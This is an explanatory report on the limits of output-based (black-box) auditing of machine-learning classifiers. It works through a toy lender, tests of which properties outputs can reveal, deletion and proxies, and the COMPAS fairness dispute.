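# Limits of output-based auditing of machine-learning classifiers: interpreting outputs and the risk of reverse engineering

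## What an output-based audit is

An output-based audit, or black-box audit, is a test of a machine-learning model in which the auditor sees only the model's outputs for a set of inputs. Regulators, journalists, academic researchers and hired firms use such audits to check software that makes decisions about people, for instance in lending and hiring. Critics say the outputs are hard to interpret and that enough of them can let someone copy the model.

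### Classifiers, labels and scores

A classifier is a function that uses the known facts about a case to guess something unknown. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of guessing from credit history and income whether a loan applicant will repay. The guess is called the label. The classifier usually computes a score first, often a probability, and a decision threshold turns the score into the label. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a Google online course, describes a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Whoever sets the threshold therefore strongly influences which emails people receive.

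A made-up lender will serve as an example. It knows each applicant's income and debt, both on a scale where zero is a fixed benchmark and figures below the benchmark are negative. It computes

z = 2·income − debt + 0.5

and approves the applicant when z is above zero. Its score is the logistic function of z, which is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 exactly when z is zero, so the lender's rule amounts to a threshold of 0.5 on the score. An applicant with income 1 and debt 1 has z = 1.5 and a score of about 0.82, and gets the loan. One with income 0 and debt 1 has z = −0.5 and a score of about 0.38, and does not.

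The lender's population has two groups, A and B. The lender approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, although its formula has no term for group membership. The approval rates can still differ because income and debt can differ between groups. *Classification* warns that deleting the sensitive attribute from a model's inputs does not make the model impartial, because other features often carry the same information.

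### The steps of an audit

The auditor first chooses a property to measure. One of the most studied is demographic parity, which holds when the classifier gives favourable outputs at the same rate in every group. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates, and for the toy lender it is 20 percentage points. Demographic parity depends only on these rates, so a company that hires from two groups at the same rate satisfies it even if it picks carefully from one group and carelessly from the other.

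Auditing some properties requires inputs with known true outcomes, or outputs more detailed than yes-or-no labels. Equality of opportunity compares true positive rates, so an auditor of the lender would need to know which applicants would have repaid. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) measures how often the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one in each group, then calculates the difference between groups. This also requires true outcomes, as well as scores, because yes-or-no labels give only a coarse ranking.

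Next the auditor assembles the audit set, the inputs on which to obtain answers. This is hard because the gap between groups depends on the population as well as the model. The toy lender would show a different gap in a town where the two groups had similar incomes and debts. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on privacy-preserving audits, describes access to the right distribution of inputs as a strong prerequisite that the usual notation hides. Some auditors use records of real cases and others construct their own. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which governs automated hiring tools and took effect in 2023, auditors may use constructed test data only where there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result (Cen and Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). They also may not infer a candidate's race or sex, so the calculation excludes candidates who did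 not state theirs, and a large file of applications can yield a small audit set.

The auditor then submits the inputs and records the answers. Each input together with its answer is a query. Suppose the audit set holds 200 applicants from each group, and the lender approves 104 from group A and 58 from group B. The approval rates are 52% and 29%, so the estimated gap is 23 points. The true gap is 20, and the difference is due to random sampling. With 200 applicants per group, the estimate can easily be off by nine points in either direction. Halving that error takes four times as many queries. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) gives the general rule that an auditor who samples at random needs on the order of 1/ε² queries per group to get within ε of the true gap. The rule holds for any kind of model.

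Finally, the auditor compares the figure with a tolerance. In the version that *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) sets out for yes-or-no classifiers, the model passes if the absolute value of the gap on the audit set is at most the tolerance. Otherwise, the auditor flags it as unfair. With a tolerance of 10 points, the toy lender fails by more than sampling error explains.

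An audit can compare groups' selection rates by subtraction or by division, and the choice can change the result. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule" uses division, requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The toy lender's ratio is 30/50, or 0.6, which fails. A lender that approved everyone in one group and 80% of the other would have the same 20-point gap but would just satisfy the rule. New York City's rule, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, also uses division. It defines an "impact ratio" as a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. For tools that return scores, it uses scoring rates instead.

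### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for how much of a model an auditor may see. With black-box access, the auditor designs inputs, queries the system and analyses the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor has full access to the system. They can read the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (how its output shifts when something inside it changes), and can train the model further. For the toy lender, an auditor with white-box access can read the numbers 2, −1 and 0.5 directly. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well.

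Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built the model and how they use it, including training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. With it, an auditor could find out which past loans the lender's model was trained on and whether the lender had already measured the gap. An auditor can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, or the reverse.

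An auditor's access to a model can fall anywhere between black-box and white-box. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, order the levels of access from the model's bare prediction, to its raw score, to its hidden layers, added one at a time from the output back towards the input. Papers differ on how to classify scores. Casper and colleagues count a model's sampling probabilities as grey-box information, while *Audit Me If You Can* calls a model that returns scores a black box. It seems most sensible to count whatever the service returns as an output. If the lender prints the score on its decision letter, an audit that collects the score is output-based.

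### Who audits, and why from the outside

Cen and Alur classify auditors by their relationship to the organisation they audit. Internal auditors work for it, external auditors are independent parties it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, have no contract with it.

Local Law 144 relies on hired auditors. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The rule disqualifies anyone who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, reports that the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective".

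Output-based audits appeal to regulators partly because they scale. Yan and Zhang point out that even Norway's well-resourced regulators can engage with only a small fraction of companies. Sending inputs and counting answers takes little effort to repeat, and the same audit can be reused when the model changes. If the toy lender replaced its formula with a neural network that took the same two inputs, the auditor could run the audit unchanged.

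Journalists and academics can often examine only a system's outputs. Some write programs that imitate ordinary users of a platform, a method called a sock puppet audit, which doesn't require the platform's consent or knowledge. Auditors who have the company's cooperation still face limits, some of them legal. Under California's consumer privacy statute, for example, the section on risk assessments does not require a business to disclose trade secrets.

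A model's outputs also show how it treats an applicant. An auditor cannot determine this from the training data or the training procedure, because the same data or procedure can produce many different models. Cen and Alur therefore regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, and call its results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. This claim is too strong, because it holds only if the provider, meaning the company or agency that holds the model, answers the auditor as it answers everyone else. Godinot and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators were making in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scam advertisements it found.

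### Hypothesis class and version space

The audit of the toy lender assumed nothing about how the lender decides. An auditor who knows something about how the lender decides can use its answers to narrow down which model it uses. In learning theory, the hypothesis class is the family of models to which the auditor knows or assumes the audited model belongs, such as all linear classifiers. The version space is the set of models in that family that agree with every answer so far.

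On a graph with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, each applicant is a point, and a linear classifier is a straight line separating approvals from rejections. The toy lender approves applicants below its line, which crosses the debt axis at 0.5 and rises by two units of debt for each unit of income.

The auditor knows that there is a line but not where it runs. The lender approves a query at income 1 and debt 0 and refuses one at income −1 and debt 0. Any line that passes between those two points, with approval on the right, is still in the version space. One such line is vertical at income 0, with approval only for incomes above 0. Another slopes downwards, with approval whenever income plus debt is above 0, which would mean that extra debt helps an applicant. The lender refuses the auditor's next query, at income 0 and debt 1, which rules out the downward-sloping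 line because income plus debt is above 0 there. The lender then approves a query at income 0 and debt 0, which rules out the vertical line.

Many lines still fit the four answers. They include the lender's own rule and the rule "approve when income − debt + 0.5 is above zero", whose line crosses the debt axis at the same place but has half the slope. These two rules disagree only about applicants who fall in the wedges between their lines, so a query about one of those applicants would distinguish them. For example, the toy lender approves an applicant with income 1 and debt 2, because z is 0.5, while the rival rule refuses the same applicant, because its sum is −0.5.

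An auditor who wants only the demographic parity gap may not need to distinguish between two rules that both fit the lender's answers. If hardly anyone in the population falls in the wedges where the rules disagree, both give nearly the same gap, and the auditor can stop. Yan and Zhang's audit therefore ends once all the models left in the version space (those consistent with the answers so far) have nearly the same gap, however much they differ otherwise. Someone who wants a copy of the lender's rule has to keep querying.

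All of this depends on having the right hypothesis class. If the lender used a decision tree, which splits applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, it could return answers that no straight line fits, and the version space would be empty.

### The two criticisms

Critics first object that the outputs are hard to interpret. The audit of the toy lender estimated a gap of 23 points, but that figure doesn't show whether income or debt is responsible, or at what income levels the gap is largest. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) say that audits that estimate a fairness figure directly offer little insight into which regions of the data drive the bias. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

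Companies object that the outputs give too much away. With enough answers, an outsider can work out the model or train an imitation of it, which is called model extraction. The toy lender's whole rule, for example, is only three numbers. Goyal and colleagues describe auditors asking for more access and companies refusing it, citing trade secrets and privacy. They note that even ordinary query access is enough to reverse engineer characteristics of a model. Ajarra and Basu see a particular risk in audits that first reconstruct the model and then measure the reconstruction, because an auditor who succeeds ends up with a copy.

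Easing one complaint tends to aggravate the other. Suppose the toy lender starts to return scores along with its labels. The auditor can now see that an applicant refused at 0.49 narrowly missed approval while one refused at 0.05 was far from it, and can begin to work out which factors affect the score, and by how much, by comparing applicants. A competitor who sees the same two scores learns how far each applicant is from the line between approval and refusal, which reveals more about where that line is than two refusals alone would. The lender can protect itself by returning only labels and limiting the number of queries, but then the auditor has little more than approval rates to work with, and can estimate those less precisely. Ajarra and Basu call this a "fundamental trade-off between model confidentiality and reliable auditing".

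## Which properties of a classifier its outputs can reveal

A classifier's outputs reveal only some facts about it. The toy lender's approval gap depends only on which applicants it approves, so an auditor who sees enough decisions can measure the gap. The auditor cannot tell from these decisions whether the lender built its formula from illegally obtained records, because a lender with lawful records could have arrived at the same formula.

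### Testable properties

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, give this distinction an exact form. They describe a property by a function s, which assigns each model a number from 0 (the property is absent) to 1. The property is testable if the following holds for any two models h₁ and h₂ in the hypothesis class:

if h₁(x) = h₂(x) for every input x, then s(h₁) = s(h₂).

An auditor can determine a property of a classifier from its outputs alone only if any two models that give the same output for every possible input also share that property. Otherwise, the auditor needs information beyond the model's outputs.

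Their main example is feature sensitivity. A model is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone can change the answer. The toy lender is sensitive to debt because it approves an applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0 but refuses one with income 0.5 and debt 2. Yadav and colleagues call two such inputs a responsive pair, and they measure sensitivity by the share of all pairs that are responsive. Sensitivity is testable because whether a pair is responsive depends only on the model's two answers, so models that give the same answers everywhere have the same share of responsive pairs.

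The same reasoning applies to the demographic parity gap, once the auditor has chosen the population to measure it on. It also applies to the difference in true positive rates, because whether an applicant repaid is a fact about the applicant, not the model's internals.

### Agreement everywhere and agreement on the audit set

Critics of output-based audits say that outputs underdetermine the model, meaning that more than one model fits the same outputs. People use "underdetermine" for two different situations.

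Sometimes the models agree on the audit set but disagree on other inputs, as the toy lender's rule and the alternative with half the slope did in the earlier example. An auditor can distinguish such models by making more queries.

Sometimes the models' labels agree on every input. Suppose another lender doubles all three numbers and approves an applicant when 4·income − 2·debt + 1 is above zero. It approves exactly the same people as the original lender, so an auditor cannot distinguish the two from labels alone. If the service also returns scores, the auditor can, because an applicant with income 1 and debt 1 scores 0.82 with the original lender and 0.95 with the other. With scores and repayment records, an auditor can also check whether 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay. This check is impossible with only labels, since both lenders give the same labels and at most one of them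 can have accurate scores.

### The argument from underdetermination

The argument against output-based audits has three premises:

1. More than one model fits the answers that the auditor has recorded.
2. Some of the models that fit comply with the rule in question, and others do not.
3. An audit establishes compliance only if every model that fits the answers complies.

It follows that an output-based audit cannot establish compliance.

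The first premise is true whether the auditor has 400 answers or all of them. The second premise holds for a complete set of answers only when the property is untestable, because for a testable property, by definition, either all the models that fit those answers comply or none do.

Real auditors have incomplete sets of outputs, so the second premise is usually true even of testable properties. A model could agree with the toy lender's on all 400 sampled applicants and still have no gap in the wider population. But the third premise is then too strict, because it requires certainty from a sample. If the model has no gap in the population and the auditor samples applicants at random, a gap of 23 points will appear in fewer than one audit in 100,000. Finding such a gap in the sample is therefore good evidence of a gap in the population, though not proof, provided the lender chose its model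 before seeing the sample.

So the argument fails for properties of the input-output function, at least where the auditor can make enough queries. An experiment from November 2026 gives some idea of what queries can reveal in practice. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on stroke patients' records and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. In some copies, the model predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients. In others, it reversed the effect of a known risk factor or had a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay. An AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could send inputs and see the model's log-odds, which correspond to the toy lender's z. It examined each flawed copy three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the copy with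 the smallest reversed effect. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

The flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, so a flaw the prompt didn't mention might be much harder to find. Still, access to a model's internals added little where the experiment allowed it. For each of two neural networks, the auditor also wrote a formula to reproduce the network's outputs. The formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in the outputs when the auditor could load the weights and 94.7% when it could only query the networks.

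The experiment also shows that a model's outputs can reveal what it computes, but that checking whether the model is right requires data about patients. Of the 601 unexpected relationships the auditor found in the unflawed models, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of variables.

### Training data, deletion and intent

The underdetermination argument holds against audits of how a model was produced. Yadav and colleagues exclude privacy and data deletion from their framework for this reason, calling them properties of the learning algorithm rather than the model.

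Deletion is the clearest example of something a classifier's outputs may not reveal. Suppose a past borrower asks the lender to erase her record and its influence on the formula. The lender can retrain without her record, but because it is one among thousands, the new formula's numbers may still be 2, −1 and 0.5. In that case, an auditor who queries the formula before and after will see no change and can't tell whether the lender retrained.

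Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even a model's weights can't establish whether it was trained on a particular record. Neural networks usually learn in small steps, and the training software computes each step by averaging over a small batch of examples. Different batches can have nearly the same average. A dishonest trainer can therefore edit the log of a training run, replacing each batch that contains the unwanted record with one that doesn't but produces almost the same step. The log then describes a run that never used the record and ends at the same model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a provider can only claim to have followed a particular deletion procedure, and that an auditor has to inspect the procedure.

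*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing forging methods do not match the original training steps closely enough to stop a verifier from detecting the substitution. This helps a verifier who holds the training log and can recompute its steps, but not an output-based auditor, who has no log to check.

Privacy guarantees have the same structure. Differential privacy, the best-known one, requires that a training procedure be almost equally likely to produce any given model whether or not one person's record is in the data. The guarantee covers all the models the procedure might have produced, but an auditor who queries the finished model sees only one of them.

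Outputs can nevertheless be evidence about training data. Membership inference methods use a model's outputs to estimate whether a given record was in its training set. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that these methods cannot serve as proof without evidence that they rarely give a positive result for a model that was not trained on the record. Nobody can measure that rate for a large model, since outsiders do not know the exact training set and cannot afford to retrain the model without the record. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence: membership inference on canaries (records planted for this purpose), watermarks in the data, and extraction of the data itself. For example, if someone plants a random twenty-digit number in a dataset and a model later outputs it, coincidence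 is a very unlikely explanation.

A recited record shows that the model had it, but a lack of recitation cannot confirm deletion, because a model may retain a record without reciting it. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven deletion methods for language models and found that none forgot the data well, preserved performance, resisted membership inference and also gave users evidence they could verify. It proposes training the model so that an auditor who compares it before and after deletion can detect a difference between deleted and retained data, while suppressing that difference in the answers that outsiders see. Verifying deletion this way therefore requires access that an ordinary output-based audit lacks.

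Outputs also cannot reveal a developer's intent. One developer might weight income at 2 because that predicts repayment best, and another because it excludes group B. Both classifiers would give applicants the same answers. An auditor would have to look for evidence of intent in emails, design documents and records of the alternatives the developer rejected.

### Two programs that compute the same function

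Function and process are harder to distinguish when a rule forbids a model to "use" a protected attribute, such as race or sex. Suppose the toy lender could run either of two programs. One computes z from income and debt. The other also looks up the applicant's group, adds 1 to z for members of group A, and subtracts it again before deciding. The two programs give the same answer for any given applicant, and changing only the applicant's group would not change it.

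An output-based audit can in principle show that both programs comply with a rule that group membership must not change any decision. Only one of them complies with a rule that the software must not read the group field, and the auditor has to see the code to check this.

In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) prove that no definition of "use" that depends on the function alone can have all four properties it ought to have to match ordinary judgement. A small example shows how the four properties conflict. Suppose that in a certain town, everyone who shares a postcode belongs to the same group. A lender's fraud check reads an applicant's stated group and postcode, and refuses the application if they don't match.

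- The check uses group membership, because changing the stated group alone can change the answer.
- Suppose the software now infers the group from the postcode instead of asking. It should still count as using group membership, because swapping an attribute for a perfect predictor of it is exactly what a ban on proxies is meant to catch.
- An inferred group never conflicts with the postcode, so the check now approves everyone. The postcode has no effect on the answer, and removing an input without effect should not alter the verdict.
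- What remains approves everyone and receives no information about group membership, so it cannot be using it.

The last verdict contradicts the second. Datta and colleagues avoid this by defining use in terms of the program's code. They look for an intermediate calculation that both predicts the protected attribute and influences the final answer, so they need access to the code.

### Proxies

Outputs can address much of the usual worry about proxies. In redlining, lenders left race out of their decisions but used the postcode, which carries much the same information in a segregated city. An auditor who changes only the race field will find no effect. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) call race's influence in such cases indirect, and in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* they devised a way to measure it without access to the model's internals.

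Their method alters the data until the other features no longer reveal the attribute, then checks how much worse the model performs. Suppose the applicant 30% of the way up the income ranking has an income of 1 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The method gives both an income of 0.7. Doing this at every rank gives the two groups the same income distribution and keeps each applicant's rank within their group. The auditor alters the other features in the same way, runs the unchanged model on the altered data and measures the drop in accuracy. If true outcomes are missing or the model is poor, the auditor can instead count how many of the model's answers change.

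Adler and colleagues tested their method for hiding a feature on artificial data in which feature B was always twice feature A, and feature C was A with the sign reversed. A decision tree trained on the data used only A and was always right, so scrambling B alone had no effect. Their method altered A as well when hiding B, because B can be calculated from A, and accuracy fell to 53%. They also used census data to train a decision tree to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. 92% of its answers stayed the same after they hid race, and 56% did after they hid capital gains.

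In the artificial example, B scored as highly influential although the tree never used it, because indirect influence measures how far a model relies on information tied to an attribute. Like the approval gap, it depends on the population as well as the function. A high score does not prove wrongdoing, because the information might be income, which a lender has good reason to consider. The method also treats features one at a time, so a combination of features may still reveal the attribute.

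A provider can also hide a proxy from simple statistics. Datta and colleagues describe a retailer that advertises baby products to customers whose purchases suggest pregnancy. To disguise this, it also sends the advertisements to non-pregnant customers who never look at advertising, so that pregnant and non-pregnant customers can receive them at the same rate overall. The evidence is still in the outputs, although Datta and colleagues take the case as a reason to look inside the model. Among customers who do look at advertising, only the pregnant ones get the advertisements, so an auditor who thinks of splitting customers that way will find the pattern with ordinary queries.

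### Very rare behaviour

A property can be testable and still cost too much to test. Suppose the lender's form asks for group membership, and changing that entry alters the decision for a share ε of all pairs of otherwise identical applications. An auditor who knows nothing about the model can try pairs at random. The chance that n pairs all miss is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To find a responsive pair with 95% probability, the auditor needs this to be at most 0.05, which gives

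n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε), or roughly 3/ε.

If one pair in 1,000 is responsive, the auditor needs 2,995 pairs. If one in a million is responsive, the auditor needs about 3 million pairs, and each pair takes two queries. Yadav and colleagues give this baseline for any kind of model. The number of queries grows as (1/ε)·log(1/δ), where ε is the fraction of pairs that are responsive and δ is the tolerated chance of a miss.

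An auditor who tries 3,000 random pairs and finds no responsive ones can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one pair in 1,000 is responsive, but not that none is. Whether the remaining doubt is tolerable depends on how the classifier is used. If one pair in a million were responsive and real applications resembled the random ones, a lender that handles 10 million applications a year would treat about ten people differently. Real applications may not resemble the random ones, though, and behaviour that is rare among random inputs can be common among actual applicants.

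Models not designed to hide anything tend to be easier to audit. Yadav and colleagues trained decision trees on three public datasets and sampled inputs at random until they found sensitivity to a chosen feature. This took an average of 176 to 905 queries for sex in credit-default data, depending on the depth of the tree, and 9 to 17 for the type of wilderness area in forest-cover data.

Knowing the hypothesis class can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. A linear classifier is sensitive to a feature exactly when that feature's weight is not zero, so the auditor can choose queries that narrow down the possible weights. The number of queries then grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. Reducing ε from one in 1,000 to one in a million roughly doubles this number, whereas it multiplies the number of random pairs needed by a thousand. Explanations from the provider can reduce the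 number of queries further.

Software testers also search for responsive pairs instead of relying on random sampling to find them. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts Themis, a tool that samples at random, with Aequitas, which searches in two phases. The search methods in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) start from two inputs that differ only in the sensitive feature and repeatedly alter the other features, guided by a measure of progress, to find a pair that the model treats differently. A responsive pair found by search is as conclusive as one found at random, but a failed search is less informative than 3,000 random misses because the auditor cannot use it to bound how common the behaviour is.

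### Rules about effects

Defenders of output-based audits can answer much of the underdetermination argument by pointing out that many standards concern only the effects of decisions. If two lenders give every applicant the same answer, no applicant is better off with one than with the other, so such a standard must treat the lenders alike, however their classifiers differ internally. To apply it, an auditor needs to know the classifier's input-output function and the people it is applied to. New York City's impact ratio is one such standard, since it is calculated from selection rates alone.

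The legal idea behind such standards is disparate impact. In the National Consumer Law Center press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) describes disparate-impact liability in lending as a ban on practices that "have discriminatory effects and also have no legitimate business justification". An output-based audit can establish the effects but not the lack of justification, which depends on matters such as whether the lender's criteria predict repayment and what other criteria the lender could have used.

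Disparate-impact liability is now in dispute in US federal lending law. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had contained an "effects test" since 1977 (NCLC, *CFPB guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections*). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The Federal Trade Commission has since stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In October, two organisations whose lawyers include the National Consumer Law Center sued over the bureau's change. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict anti-discrimination rules (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*).

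The same audit of a lender can therefore carry different weight in different places. A 20-point gap in approval rates between groups is the start of a case where the law considers effects, but it is weak evidence on its own where a claimant must show that the lender treated people differently because of their group. Different decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in group membership would be much stronger evidence, provided that the lender's model takes group membership as an input. If the model uses a proxy instead, and the question is whether someone chose it in order to treat the groups differently, the claimant will need the lender's documents.

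## Why correct outputs can still be hard to interpret

Even if every answer is truthful and the provider hides nothing, the auditor must still choose a metric, a population and often a threshold to reach a verdict. This is true even when the standard concerns only effects. The auditor may also need facts about people that no classifier can supply.

### Ratios and gaps

One tool approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. Another approves 10% of group A and 7.5% of group B. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.75 for both tools, so both fail the four-fifths rule. But the gaps between the rates are 15 and 2.5 percentage points, so an auditor with a 5-point tolerance fails the first tool and passes the second.

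Yan and Zhang suggest that a small demographic parity gap may be thought of as a "stronger version" of the four-fifths rule. That holds only when approval rates are high enough. If the favoured group's approval rate is r and the gap is g, the rule requires the ratio (r − g)/r to be at least 0.8, so g can be at most a fifth of r. A 5-point gap therefore satisfies the rule when r is 25% or more and breaks it when r is lower. A tool that picks a few candidates from a large pool can have a tiny gap but a very low ratio.

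The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The selective tool refuses 90% of group A and 92.5% of group B, and the ratio of those rates is 0.97, which looks close to equal. The gap is 2.5 points whether the auditor counts refusals or approvals. Given the same outputs, someone who wants to know how many people in group B lose out will prefer the gap, which amounts to 25 extra refusals per thousand group B applicants, while someone who wants to compare one applicant's chances with another's will prefer the ratio of approvals.

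### Who applies

The toy lender approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Suppose it approves 80% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants in both groups, but half of group A's applicants have high incomes and only a sixth of group B's do. Of 600 applicants from group B, it approves 80 of the 100 with high incomes and 100 of the 500 with low incomes, for a total of 180, or 30%.

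The lender then stops advertising in poorer neighbourhoods, and 400 of the low-income people in group B no longer apply. It now approves 80 of the 100 high-income applicants and 20 of the 100 remaining low-income applicants, or 50% overall. The gap has disappeared, even though the formula is the same and 80 fewer people in group B have loans. An auditor who used only the newer applications would report parity. The auditor could avoid this by using the old population for every audit, but would then be measuring the lender on people who no longer apply.

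### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over a classifier's outputs was about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, which its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), labels low risk (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

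ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters could not run COMPAS themselves. Through a public records request they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 pretrial cases and matched them with county criminal records by name and date of birth. A new arrest within two years counted as reoffending, with exceptions such as traffic tickets, and a medium or high score counted as a prediction of it. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 defendants, including these:

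| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (non-reoffenders with a medium or high score) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders with a low score) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (people with a medium or high score who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |

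ProPublica based its argument on the two error rates. It also ran a regression that held age group, sex, criminal record and later reoffending constant, and found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. According to Rodà's *The COMPAS case*, the company argued that its tool was fair because its predictive values were about the same for black and white defendants, meaning that those with a medium or high score were about equally likely to reoffend. A separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased.

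Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's threshold, which grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites the company's user guide, which says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The response adds that the disparity was "starker" when only high scores were counted. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as their white counterparts to get a high score, 16% against 5%. Although that ratio was larger, the gap between the two false positive rates shrank from 21 percentage points to 11.

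One of ProPublica's replies wrongly inferred from the likelihood ratio that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than black defendants with higher scores. In ProPublica's own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants with higher scores. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending. A higher score raised the odds more for white defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with.

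### When base rates differ

ProPublica and Northpointe were citing different rows of the same table, and arithmetic prevents a tool like COMPAS from satisfying both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. The tool correctly flags a share p·(1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

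FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a tool had a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both groups. The formula then gives false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. The tool's designer could equalise these rates only by making the predictive values or the false negative rates unequal.

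Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. The other two conditions are that positives have the same average score in both groups, and that negatives do too. Call these averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

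p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, and therefore y = p/(1 − p) · (1 − x).

Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if prediction is perfect, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even if the conditions are relaxed slightly, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

The same conflict appears when the Broward defendants are split by sex. Rodà finds that 65% of men with medium or high scores reoffended but only 52% of women, and takes this as a sign that COMPAS was harsher on women. But Rodà's counts also give a false positive rate of 30% for both sexes, and false negative rates of 38% for men and 40% for women. So COMPAS had nearly equal error rates by sex and nearly equal predictive values by race. A defender of COMPAS could cite error rates for sex and predictive values for race, and a critic could do the reverse.

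The formula shows that ProPublica was bound to find some imbalance, but that imbalance can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a case where every defendant rated high-risk gets the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is then the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With ProPublica's rates and sentences ranging from one to five years, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about ten months longer on average.

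### Missing and doubtful outcomes

Calculating error rates and predictive values requires true outcomes, but the Broward data record arrests, which are a rough substitute for crimes. Suppose that 40% of each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 70% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 36% and 28%, and an auditor would be trying to explain a difference that policing had created. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on such datasets, describes criminal justice data as the product of noisy measurements and individual judgements.

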